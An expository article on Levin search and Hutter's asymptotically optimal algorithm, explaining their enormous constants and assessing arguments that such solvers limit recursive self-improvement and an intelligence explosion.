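# What asymptotically optimal problem solvers imply about recursive self-improvement

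## Universal search and recursive self-improvement

Universal search solves problems by running all possible computer programs side by side and checking their outputs. Leonid Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) announced the first such method, now known as Levin search, for problems whose answers are quick to check. Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) introduced a different one, Hutter's algorithm, which also covers problems without a quick check. Neither algorithm has built-in knowledge of the problem at hand, yet each is provably as fast as any algorithm in a broad class, up to constants that don't depend on the problem's size. Computer scientists call an algorithm with this property asymptotically optimal, and one that has it over so broad a class is a universal solver.

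In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself, then uses the improvement to improve itself further. Since the 1960s, a number of writers have argued that this process could take machine intelligence far beyond the human level in a short time. But if a problem solver that is optimal up to constants already exists, and its description fits on a page, it is not obvious what a self-improving machine would still have to discover. The answer depends largely on the size of the constants.

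### Programs, running time and constants

A program here is a string of bits that a fixed general-purpose computer reads and carries out. The length of a program p, written l(p), is its number of bits. One character of plain text usually takes eight bits, so a ten-character program has length 80. The length depends on the computer, since a task that needs one instruction on one machine may need a hundred on another. Hutter (2007) notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any given output by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the output. In Levin search, however, the length appears in an exponent, so even a fixed difference in bits can multiply the search time by a large factor.

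A program's running time is the number of steps it takes, which depends on the problem instance. For example, if the problem is factoring whole numbers, the number 8,051 is one instance. Theorists mostly care how running time grows with the size n of the instance.

They describe that growth in O-notation. A running time is O(n) if, for some constant c, it never exceeds c·n once n is large enough. The notation omits c, so an algorithm that needs 3n steps and one that needs 3,000,000,000n steps are both O(n). On an instance of size 1,000, a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes the first in three microseconds and the second in fifty minutes. The second takes a billion times as long at every size.

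An algorithm with a better order of growth can also be slower than one with a worse order unless the input is very large. The schoolbook way of multiplying two n×n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps, and a more sophisticated method takes c·n^2.81 steps for some constant c. If c were 20, the second method would be faster only for tables with more than about 180,000 rows. Hutter, who uses this example, judged that the real constant made the method impractical. He avoids O-notation as far as he can because it hides constants, even one as large as 10^42.

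### Levin search

If two programs search a game tree in different ways and nobody knows which will find the answer sooner, a machine can run both at once, giving each half of its time, and stop when one finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

Levin search extends this to all programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all get equal shares of the time. Each program p gets a fraction 2^(-l(p)), where l(p) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and each further bit halves the share. These shares act as a prior, a set of probabilities given to programs before the solver has tried any of them, that favours short programs.

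The programs' shares of the machine's time must sum to at most 1. If every bit string counted as a program, the 2^n strings of length n would each get a share of 2^(-n), so the programs of any one length would use all the time. The search therefore runs only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. The Kraft inequality guarantees that the shares of such a set sum to at most 1.

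Most of the programs are useless. Some never halt, and others print something irrelevant. The search therefore runs a checking routine on every output and stops at the first correct answer. A sequential computer can simulate this process in rounds. In round i it runs every program p shorter than i bits for 2^i · 2^(-l(p)) steps, then restarts them in the next round with twice the total budget.

The bound on the total time follows in a few lines. Let p be any program that solves the instance x, and let T be its running time on x plus the time needed to check its answer. Since p gets the fraction 2^(-l(p)) of all steps, it has had its T steps by the time the machine has done 2^(l(p)) · T steps in total. By then p has produced its answer and the answer has passed the check. Some other program may have ended the search sooner, but the search cannot run longer. Hence

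time of Levin search on x ≤ 2^(l(p)) · (running time of p on x + checking time).

Working in rounds increases the total running time by at most a further factor of four, because the budget doubles each round. The final round's budget is less than twice what is needed, and all the earlier rounds together take less time than the final one.

The inequality holds for every successful p at once, so nobody needs to know which p is best. The multiplier 2^(l(p)) depends on p but not on the instance, as asymptotic optimality requires. If a 20-bit program solves an instance in 1,000 steps and the check takes 100 more, Levin search needs at most about 1.15 billion steps, or roughly a second on the machine above. But 20 bits is a tiny program. Trevisan (2010) notes in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that the search may be extremely slow even on instances that a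 ten-byte program solves quickly. Ten bytes is 80 bits, which makes the multiplier 2^80, or about 10^24.

The bound includes the time needed to check an answer, so the method suits problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. The standard example is factoring, because one multiplication confirms a proposed factorisation. Other examples are finding a proof of a theorem and finding an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula. In general, these are inversion problems, in which the task is to find a y with g(y) = x, given x and an easily computed function g.

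The search never stops if no solution exists, so it cannot by itself establish that a formula has no satisfying assignment. It also does not help with multiplying matrices because, according to Hutter, the known ways of checking a product take about as long as computing it. He also says the search cannot handle reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. His own algorithm needs no checker because it searches for proofs that a program is correct.

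### Where universal search came from

Universal search came out of a Soviet dispute about exhaustive search. Levin gives his side of it in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, the text of a 2021 talk. In the 1950s, Russian mathematicians were reading Claude Shannon, many of whose constructions required a search through every configuration, and they wanted to know whether such a search could be avoided. Sergei Yablonsky, who was influential in Soviet science, claimed to have shown that for some problems it could not. Andrei Kolmogorov thought the claim baseless because the proof covered only one type of algorithm.

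Levin, then Kolmogorov's student, was more excited by an algorithm that solves search problems optimally, up to a constant factor. Kolmogorov and, independently, the American Ray Solomonoff had used a single universal program to define the complexity of a string of symbols. Levin saw that a similar construction gave such an algorithm for a certain tiling puzzle, and therefore for every search problem, since they all translate into the puzzle.

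Kolmogorov was unimpressed by the optimal algorithm because he found it too abstract. He cared much more about the remark that all search problems translate into one, an idea that developed into what is now called NP-completeness. According to Levin's web page *Hardness of Search Problems*, Kolmogorov agreed to support publication of the optimal algorithm if Levin also included his results on translating search problems into one another. Levin was in political trouble and feared a ban on publishing, so he submitted several papers in 1972. The journal received this two-page paper on 7 June and published it the next year.

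The optimality result is Theorem 2 of the paper, which neither proves it nor describes the algorithm. Trakhtenbrot (1984), who took part in the Soviet debates, recalls that his group in Novosibirsk never learned of Levin's algorithm and that Vladimir Sazonov later published one of his own. Trakhtenbrot thought readers were too struck by the other half of the paper to notice the theorem. *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues* likewise describes the theorem as having been "virtually unknown". Levin's algorithm, as Trakhtenbrot reports it, tries candidate answers in order of program length plus the logarithm of running time, so one extra bit of program counts as much as a doubling of the time, as in the bound above.

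Levin has never accepted that the constants must be enormous. Human brains evolved for life in the trees but can prove Fermat's theorem, so he suspects that they contain some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. To make this suspicion formal, he asks whether every algorithm for a complete search problem (one into which all other search problems can be translated) can be outrun tenfold on some infinite set of instances, or whether there is a "perfect" algorithm that cannot. The question was still open when he gave the talk.

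### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) quotes the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the field's founding meeting, which lists self-improvement among seven aspects of the artificial intelligence problem. Ten years later, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage.

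Later writers have tightened the definition. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky reserved "recursive self-improvement" for self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve, as opposed to skill at some task. A program that rewrites itself to play better chess but is no better at rewriting programs afterwards does not qualify. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a testable criterion. A system must help build a successor that is itself better at improving systems, so that the next step of similar size takes less effort or the same effort produces a bigger step, and this must continue from one successor to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together, not only through one program editing its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026)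 counts better training data and a better division of labour among many systems as improvements, as well as better code.

Solomonoff, whose work had helped inspire Levin's, put the feedback into equations. In the model of Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending adds researchers, so dc/dt = R·x. Researchers make computing cheaper at a rate proportional to their number, so d(ln x)/dt = A·c, where Solomonoff sets A so that one community's worth of effort doubles x every four years. Together these give

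dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because growth rises with the square of c, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date. That date is about 11 years off if each year's spending would buy a tenth of a community at starting prices, and a little over 21 years off if it would buy a hundredth. Solomonoff did not believe the community would become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the equations break down before then. He did think hundredfold growth within the 11 years was very likely.

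In this model, the quantity of computing grows, and the artificial researchers become more numerous but no smarter. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. A singularity, strictly defined, is an infinite change in some observable quantity in finite time. The laws of physics probably forbid this, but an explosion that stops short of infinity could still transform the world.

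Hutter illustrates the difference between speed and intelligence with an agent and its surroundings. If both speed up equally, their interaction does not change. He also asks whether, of two programs that respond identically to every input, the faster is the more intelligent. Hall admits that it is hard not to call a human-level machine more powerful if it runs a thousand times faster and can read a book in a second, but he too tries to separate processor speed from the ability to learn. The distinction matters for universal solvers because the theorems about them concern only how fast they reach an answer.

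The dispute also involves AIXI and the Gödel machine. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which is incomputable and has the highest possible score on one formal measure of intelligence. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

### Three claims against an explosion

From this material people have drawn three conclusions, each of which would deflate recursive self-improvement in its own way.

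- **Only a constant factor is left to gain.** If a known algorithm already matches every rival up to constants, no chain of self-improvements, however long, can do more than shrink those constants.
- **Rewriting oneself is unnecessary.** A solver that runs all programs is already running whatever better program it might have turned itself into. Hutter's 2002 paper uses reasoning of this kind on a small scale, to show that a crude version of universal search is at most a constant factor slower than a refined one, because the refined version is itself among the programs that the crude one runs.
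- **A maximum makes an explosion impossible.** If AIXI has the highest score that any agent can have, intelligence has a ceiling. Hutter states this inference himself, but only "at face value".

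## What the optimality theorems guarantee and how large their constants are

Levin search needs a way to check answers, and it may take 2^(l(p)) times as long as the program p it is compared with. Hutter's algorithm needs no checker, and its multiplier is 5 for every p. However, it also adds a fixed number of steps to the running time, more than any physical computer could complete.

### How Hutter's algorithm works

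The user gives Hutter's algorithm a specification p*, which defines the right answer for every input x. Usually p* is a correct but slow program, such as the schoolbook method for multiplying matrices, though it can also be a definition in formal logic. The algorithm searches for a faster program that computes the same thing. Running a candidate on x doesn't show whether its answer is right, so the algorithm looks for a proof that the candidate agrees with p* on every input.

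Hutter divides the work among three processes that run in parallel. Process A gets 10% of the machine's time. It goes through all the proofs in a fixed formal system, shortest first, and checks the last line of each. When that line states that a program p gives the same output as p* on every input and never takes more than t(x) steps, A adds the pair (p, t) to a list. The bound t is itself a program that reads an input and prints a number of steps.

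Process B, which also gets 10% of the time, computes each listed bound for the given input. It divides its time as Levin search does, giving the pair (p, t) a fraction 2^(-l(p)-l(t)), and keeps track of the program with the smallest bound found so far. The selected program can differ between inputs, because one program may have the better bound on small inputs and another on large ones.

Process C gets the other 80% and produces the answer. It runs the current best program on x for 1 step, then starts over with whichever program is best by then and runs it for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on. As soon as a program halts within its allotted steps, C prints the output and all three processes stop. At the start the list is empty, so C runs p*. C runs only p* and programs that provably agree with it, so the answer is right as long as the formal system proves only true statements.

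### The bound and where its terms come from

Let p be any program that provably computes the same function as p*, and whose running time provably never exceeds t_p(x). Write time_{t_p}(x) for the time it takes to compute that bound. Hutter's Theorem 1 is that, for every input x,

time of Hutter's algorithm on x ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_{t_p}(x) + c_p.

The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x, and nobody needs to know p, its bound or the proof beforehand. Hutter estimates the constants as

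d_p = 40·2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) and c_p = 40·2^(l(proof)+1)·O(l(proof)²),

where l(proof) is the length in bits of the proof about p.

The term c_p is the time needed to find the proof. Fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs have l bits or fewer. A proof of l bits has at most about l lines, and A may have to reread the whole proof to check each line, so checking a proof takes O(l²) steps. Since A gets a tenth of the computation time, it reaches the proof within 10·2^(l+1)·O(l²) total steps.

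The middle term is the time spent evaluating the bound. B gives t_p a fraction 2^(-l(p)-l(t_p)) of its tenth of the computing time, so the evaluation takes 10·2^(l(p)+l(t_p))·time_{t_p}(x) steps. When B finishes, at time T, C may be partway through a long run of some slower program. Because C's time allotments double, the time lost to that run is limited. If p is quick, the whole computation ends by 4T, which raises both factors of 10 to 40.

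If p takes longer than that, C has to reach an allotment larger than t_p(x). The first such allotment is at most 2·t_p(x), and the earlier ones total less than 2·t_p(x). C therefore does at most 4·t_p(x) steps, which take at most 5·t_p(x) at 80% of the machine's speed. The theorem's bound is the sum of the bounds for the two cases.

For many practical problems the middle term grows much more slowly than the running time, since a formula such as 2n³ takes very few steps to evaluate. But some programs have no good bound that is easy to compute. Hutter's example is exact programs for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The only bound available may then be the running time itself, which B can find only by running p and counting its steps. In that case the middle term is d_p times the running time of p, and the multiplier rises from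 5 to 5 + d_p, which is exponential like the multiplier in Levin search.

Published sources differ on the factor of 5. Hutter can reduce it to 4 + ε, for any ε > 0, by giving C a larger share of the machine, but d_p and c_p then grow in proportion to 1/ε. He reports that he could not reduce it further. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a factor below 1 + ε and cites Hutter's 2002 paper, but that paper contains no such figure, and Hutter's web page for it still gives 5.

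The lower figure is attainable, though, if C stops restarting programs. C tracks the most steps its current program may still need, which is the proven bound minus the steps already done, and switches only when a new program's entire bound is smaller. Once B has evaluated t_p(x), at time T, C needs at most t_p(x) further steps, because it either switches to p or stays with a program whose remaining bound is no larger. Any later switch only reduces the number of steps left. If C has a share s of the machine, the total time is at most T + t_p(x)/s, and s can be arbitrarily close to 1. A multiplier of 1.01 leaves about half a percent of the machine for each of A and B, which makes d_p and c_p about five times as large as Hutter's.

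### How large the constants are

Hutter calls his bounds for the two constants "tremendous". The table gives c_p for three proof lengths, assuming the constant hidden in O(l²) is 1.

| Length of proof | As plain text | c_p, in steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 13 characters | 10^36 | 10^27 seconds |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 10^309 | 10^300 seconds |
| 10,000 bits | 1,250 characters | 10^3020 | 10^3011 seconds |

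The universe is about 4·10^17 seconds old. Even a 1,000-bit proof is too short for most purposes, because its last line has to spell out both p and p*. Two programs of 60 characters each would fill almost the whole proof, leaving little room for the reasoning. Schmidhuber estimates that the slowdowns in such methods are far more than 10^1000.

The solver takes the c_p steps only once if it remembers its proofs. Process A does not use x, so Hutter lets it save its position and resume there when the next input arrives. Averaged over a trillion inputs, c_p would still be 10^297 steps per input in the 1,000-bit case.

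The middle term recurs on every run because B has to evaluate the bounds for each x. For a program of 500 bits with a bound of 100 bits, d_p is about 10^182, so even when the proof is already on the list, the theorem allows the solver about 10^182 times as long as it takes to compute the bound. On a machine that can't run processes in parallel, A and B have to work in rounds, as Levin search does, and Hutter estimates that this multiplies both constants by a further factor of up to four.

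These figures are upper limits, and a particular run may finish much sooner, usually because C has finished running p*. In any run short enough for a person to wait for, A will almost certainly have found no useful proof, so the user gets the output of p* after up to five times as long as p* would take alone.

Hutter suggests two ways to shrink the constants. A sophisticated theorem prover could replace the enumeration of all proofs, perhaps for a limited class of problems. He also suggests, more speculatively, writing proofs in a "holographic" format that a machine can check extremely fast, which he expects to reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. That looks too hopeful for c_p, because checking contributes only the factor l². The factor 2^(l+1) is the number of candidate proofs, which faster checking doesn't reduce.

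### Why the rivals need proofs

Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless sequence of ever faster ones that no algorithm can generate. No solver could match every program in such a sequence up to constants. Hutter avoids this problem by considering only programs that have a proof of correctness and speed.

He considers this a weak restriction for well-specified problems, such as solving a combinatorial puzzle or computing digits of π, because people who devise algorithms for them usually prove that the algorithms work. He concedes that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, such as recognising a face in a photograph. Nobody has formally defined the right answer for that task, so there is nothing to prove a program equivalent to.

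Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that although Hutter's algorithm always gives the same answers as p*, the formal system it searches cannot prove this. Such a proof would amount to proving the system consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Hutter's algorithm therefore never appears on its own list of programs.

Hutter's second theorem is that the fastest program for a task is among the shortest. The proof takes the shortest program provably equivalent to p* and gives it to Hutter's algorithm as the specification. The combined program is only a fixed number of bits longer than that shortest program, and Theorem 1 applies to it. Hutter concludes that longer programs cannot improve the order of growth. They can save only a finite number of steps, though that number may be something like 10^309.

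### The order of the quantifiers

Under Theorem 1, every rival p has a pair of constants for which the bound holds on every input x. The constants don't depend on x, but they do depend on p, and no single pair works for every rival and every input.

For every input x₀, there is a program that stores the right answer to x₀ and runs p* on anything else. This program provably agrees with p*, because running p* on x₀ proves that the stored answer is correct. On x₀, it only has to read the input, recognise it and print the answer. If all these programs shared the same constants, Hutter's algorithm could solve every input of every problem in little more than the time needed to read it and print the answer, but some problems provably take longer. The constants must therefore grow with x₀. The formulas allow this because the program contains x₀ and its answer, which makes l(p) large, and the proof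 is longer still.

The order of the quantifiers also means that the guarantee excludes almost nothing on a finite set of inputs. Take all inputs of up to a million bits, and let q be any program that eventually gives the right answer to each. One of these inputs takes q longest, and c is the number of steps it takes. Then, for every input in the set and every rival p,

time of q on x ≤ 5·t_p(x) + c.

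So however badly q is written, it satisfies a bound of the same form as Hutter's, with one constant for all rivals. People give computers only finitely many inputs in any finite period. A perfectly efficient solver would also remain asymptotically optimal if it were made to count to 10^309 before each answer.

Hutter gives formulas for his constants, so Theorem 1 does exclude running times above the value of the formula. But it describes how the solver's time grows only once 5·t_p(x) is as large as c_p. Suppose that p multiplies two n×n matrices in n^2.25 steps and has a proof of 1,000 bits. The two terms are then equal when n is about 10^137, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

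### Matrix multiplication

Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication, taking p* to be the schoolbook method and the rival to be Strassen's 1969 method, which takes c·n^2.81 steps. Strassen's method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and the saving compounds because the entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix. Computing its time bound takes only about log² n steps, so Hutter's algorithm, given only the schoolbook method, is as fast as Strassen's up to a factor of 5 once n is large enough. Hutter adds that nobody knew whether a program could multiply matrices in d·n² log n steps. If one existed with the necessary proofs, his algorithm would already match it up to the same factor.

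Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) trace the history of the best known exponent for matrix multiplication in their blog post *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* It fell only from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371177 in August 2026, when Google DeepMind's AI-based optimiser improved it slightly. OpenAI then lowered it to 9/4 in October 2026. OpenAI's proof did not construct the algorithms, but later that month Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit method for every γ > 0 that takes O(n^(9/4+γ)) arithmetic operations. He calls it "galactic" because the constants hidden in the O-notation are enormous.

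A universal solver could use these matrix multiplication methods before anyone had written them down. Each one depends on a finite algebraic identity like Strassen's, which anybody can verify by multiplying it out, so a proof of correctness exists even if nobody has found the identity. Hutter's algorithm, started from the schoolbook method, therefore already ran in O(n^(9/4+γ)) time for every γ > 0 when he published it in 2002. The best exponent known at the time was 2.376.

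Each value of γ corresponds to a different rival, with its own constants. Fortnow and Gasarch mention that a problem might have no best exponent, only a sequence of algorithms with exponents such as 2.1, 2.01, 2.001 and so on. Each algorithm in the sequence is eventually slower than the next, but if all of them had the necessary proofs, a single universal solver would match every one up to constants. This is possible only because the constants can differ between rivals.

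A lower bound on matrix multiplication bears on Hutter's hypothetical n² log n program. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI released the result in a 111-page preprint on 24 November 2026. It covers arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, give the bound as at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, whatever the number system, so no method of this kind can take n² log n steps. They note that nobody has a comparable bound for programs that manipulate individual bits. Hutter had suggested using only entries of 0 and 1, to avoid complications with long numbers, and in that version his program could still exist.

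Hutter ends his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs will typically lead to programs that are fast or slow at practical problem sizes. His examples suggested slow ones, though he thought this might only reflect "our inability to do better". Pass's method is also slow at those sizes.

### Linear programming

Linear programming means choosing values for d variables to make a total as large or as small as possible, subject to n constraints. The total and the constraints are linear, meaning they only add up multiples of the variables. One example is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, a post by Huiberts, a researcher in the field, explains that since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, theorists have known how to solve the problem in time polynomial in n, d and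 L, where L is the number of bits in the data. But longer numbers make each operation slower and also increase the number of operations. Theorists still lacked a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of operations depends only on n and d.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reports that OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, says the paper on linear programming is 58 pages long and answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems. The proof checker Lean has verified the paper's key claims.

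If someone in 2002 had given Hutter's algorithm a textbook linear programming solver as p*, its running time would have been of the same order as that of OpenAI's algorithm from the beginning. Theorem 1 covers OpenAI's algorithm because there are proofs of both its correctness and its speed. This argument has one gap, since the theorem is about machine steps and strong polynomiality is about the number of arithmetic operations.

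The theorem carries over if the machine meets two conditions. The proof works for any definition of a step, as long as the solver and all the programs it runs use the same one. The machine must therefore perform an arithmetic operation or a comparison in one step, however long the numbers, as Hutter assumes in his matrix example. It must also be able to simulate any program of its own kind, interrupt it and switch to another without losing speed. An ordinary model of a computer with addressable memory comes close enough. It needs a fixed number of instructions to fetch, decode and carry out each instruction of the program it simulates, which only raises the factor of 5 to a larger constant.

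The other two terms do not depend on L either. The term c_p is constant because process A never reads the input. The time bound for a strongly polynomial algorithm is a polynomial in n and d, which takes a fixed number of operations to evaluate, so the middle term is also constant. The total bound is therefore 5 times a polynomial in n and d, plus constants.

The usual definition of strongly polynomial also requires numbers to stay reasonably short during the computation. Hutter's algorithm may violate this, because a program it tries could square a number repeatedly, doubling its length each time. To fix this, the algorithm can admit only programs and bounds that provably keep their numbers below a length limit set in advance, and p* must obey the limit too. The guarantee then covers every rival that respects the same limit.

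Levin search also matches the new algorithm up to a constant factor, and it needs no proof about the algorithm because a solution to a linear program is easy to check. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and if a solution to each has the same total, both are optimal. Checking the pair takes roughly n·d operations. The constant factor is 2^(l(p)), so if the new algorithm needed 10,000 characters of code, Levin search might take 10^24082 times as long.

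None of this was useful before November 2026. On any run short enough to finish, Hutter's algorithm would only have run the textbook solver, taking up to five times as long. No one could have known that it was strongly polynomial, either. Timing it could not have shown this, because timings cover only finitely many inputs, and a proof would have solved Smale's problem by showing that a strongly polynomial algorithm exists. OpenAI's algorithm settled both questions because it is an explicit program with a proven bound.

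## The argument that only a constant factor is left to gain

One argument against an intelligence explosion starts from the fact that Levin search runs every program, including those that improve themselves. In its strongest form, the argument has three steps.

1. Levin search runs the seed program s, from which a chain of self-improvements starts, and so it also runs every improvement that s makes to itself.
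2. The whole chain can therefore beat Levin search by a factor of at most about 2^(l(s)), where l(s) is the length of the seed in bits.
3. A gain with an upper limit cannot amount to an explosion.

The argument's first step is correct for programs that run on a fixed machine and receive only the problem instance x. This includes a program s that edits its own code, because its starting text and x together determine every later edit. When Levin search gives s a share of the machine's time, all later versions of s run within that share.

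The second step applies the bound on Levin search, with s as the rival program. The chain's running time in that bound includes the time it spends rewriting itself. Suppose s rewrites itself for a year and then solves x in one second. The bound allows Levin search 2^(l(s)) times a year and a second, about 30 million times longer than 2^(l(s)) seconds. The improved program may therefore be ahead by a factor much larger than 2^(l(s)) on a single problem. The second step holds if x is a whole workload, such as a thousand theorems to prove, that the seed receives at the start, because the year of rewriting then counts only once.

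Hutter's algorithm does not support the argument any better, despite its multiplier of 5. A program that will rewrite itself several times usually has no proven time bound that can be computed quickly, so the multiplier is again exponential in the program's length. The theorem also requires a proof that every later version still gives the right answers.

Hutter proves a small instance of the first two steps. SIMPLE, a crude form of universal search from a textbook by Li and Vitányi, numbers all programs and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, ..., so program k gets one step in every 2^k. The textbook's refined version, SEARCH, is Levin search carried out in rounds. Li and Vitányi suggested that SIMPLE falls further behind SEARCH as k grows. Hutter replied that SEARCH is itself one of the numbered programs. If its number is m, SIMPLE gives it one step in every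 2^m, so SIMPLE is never more than about 2^m times slower than SEARCH.

Hutter adds that people should still use SEARCH, because 2^m is "rather large". In this numbering, a program of l bits has a number of at least 2^(l/2). Even if somebody wrote SEARCH in 100 bits, about 12 characters, m would be at least 2^50, and 2^m would have more than 300 trillion digits.

### Published versions

No published text seems to contain all three steps, so the argument as a whole is a reconstruction. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* comes closest to the first two, though he rejects the conclusion. He says that Levin search and Hutter's algorithm learn nothing from one problem to the next, and that learning would gain them nothing asymptotically. He replies that constants matter in the real world. The last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final is only a constant factor slower than the winner,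 but still loses.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes a similar argument by contradiction. If a program R cannot solve some problem but rewrites itself into a version that can, then R could solve the problem after all, because the rewriting was part of R's own activity. Yampolskiy concludes that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as its product.

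This argument works only if "cannot solve" means that R will never solve the problem, however long it runs and however much it changes. In that sense, no program can become able to solve a problem it couldn't solve before, but this has no bearing on speed. If the definition includes a time limit, the contradiction disappears. R might need a thousand years to solve the problem with its current code, but only an hour if it first spends a month rewriting itself. With a one-hour limit, it would fail before the rewriting and succeed afterwards.

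In a 2017 blog post, Beren Millidge argues that recursive self-improvement must eventually reach diminishing returns, because an optimal algorithm must exist and complexity theory limits what any algorithm can do. After that, only more hardware can add intelligence, and the returns on hardware will diminish too. Millidge does not conclude that an explosion is impossible. He expects an initial burst of improvement and places the limit far above anything people can now understand.

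His premise that an optimal algorithm must exist is doubtful if "optimal" means fastest, since Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program. If it means optimal up to a constant factor, such an algorithm has been known since 1973, and people have still found better ones.

### Problems and machines that the bound does not cover

Levin search needs a quick way to check each answer, and many tasks that people might give a powerful AI, such as writing a business plan or a foreign policy, have none. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes an extreme case in which an agent that learns from rewards may need its whole lifetime to evaluate one way of behaving, so a search could test only one program.

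Improvements to an AI are hard to check. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. He adds that a change may make a system better at chess but worse at poker, which leaves it unclear whether the change is an improvement. The constant-factor argument still holds if the answer to the final problem can be checked, because Levin search checks only final answers and lets the seed improve itself by any method. But the argument then covers only the chain's performance on problems with checkable answers.

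The bound also assumes that both programs run on the same machine and get the same input. A self-improving system might rent more servers, design a faster chip or run a laboratory experiment. Its behaviour would then depend on hardware or data that neither its starting text nor x contains, and a search on the original machine couldn't reproduce it. Running Levin search on the larger machine, with the new data as part of its input, would make the comparison valid again. But the search would then start with hardware and data that the seed had to obtain for itself.

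The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved a result with the same limitation. In Yampolskiy's account, the algorithmic complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program (the length of the shortest program that prints it) grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because anyone who has the seed program and n can reconstruct that version by running the chain of self-improvements. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

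Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepts the proof but denies that it matters. The proof would rule out a real intelligence explosion only if doing impressive things required an isolated machine to raise its own algorithmic complexity, a premise he calls "blatantly false". He also counts it as self-improvement when a system builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy server time.

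Algorithmic complexity is a poor measure of ability even for an isolated machine. A short program can work out the perfect move for every position in draughts, so a complete table of those moves has low complexity. A machine that stores the table can play perfectly at once, while one that stores only the program must first compute the moves. Yudkowsky names one ability that does require higher complexity, predicting the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow faster than any sequence a program can compute. He thinks even a civilisation spanning a galaxy could probably not predict them very far, so a limit on this ability matters little.

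### A seed of fifty characters

Even when all its conditions hold, the bound allows a gain larger than any physical computer could demonstrate. *Computational capacity of the universe* (Seth Lloyd, 2002) estimates how many elementary operations the universe can have performed since the Big Bang. The estimate starts from the Margolus–Levitin theorem of quantum mechanics, by which a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant.

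Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter within the cosmic horizon. If the density of matter is ρ, the age of the universe is t and the speed of light is c, the horizon encloses a volume of about (ct)³ and an energy of about ρc²·(ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120.

This is the most that a computer made of all that matter could have done if it had run since the beginning. Including gravitational energy would at most double it.

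A 400-bit program is 50 characters of plain text, and 2^400 is about 2.6·10^120. If Levin search had run on Lloyd's universal computer since the Big Bang, it would not yet have completed one step of such a program. So for any seed of 50 characters or more, the bound allows Levin search more operations than the universe can have performed, even if the seed solves the problem in one step. The bound therefore doesn't rule out any observable advantage of such a seed over Levin search.

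Existing computers fall far short of Lloyd's limit. He estimates, erring on the high side, that all the computers ever built had performed around 10^31 operations by about 2001. That is about 2^103, enough to give one step to a 13-character program. A billion times as much computing would lengthen that program by only 30 bits, or fewer than four characters.

Schmidhuber sets a slightly higher limit, remarking that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe.

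An actual seed would be far longer. For a one-megabyte program, the multiplier 2^(l(s)) has about 2.4 million digits. The bound also holds for the shortest program that behaves the same way, so compressing the seed helps, but a hundredfold compression still leaves 80,000 bits. Someone could also make l(s) tiny by building a machine on which a single instruction starts the whole seed, but they would have to write the seed first.

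The theorem doesn't show that the chain's advantage is large, either, because 2^(l(s)) is only an upper limit. Some very short program might solve the same problems almost as fast. The argument would then depend on a fact about very short programs that nobody has established.

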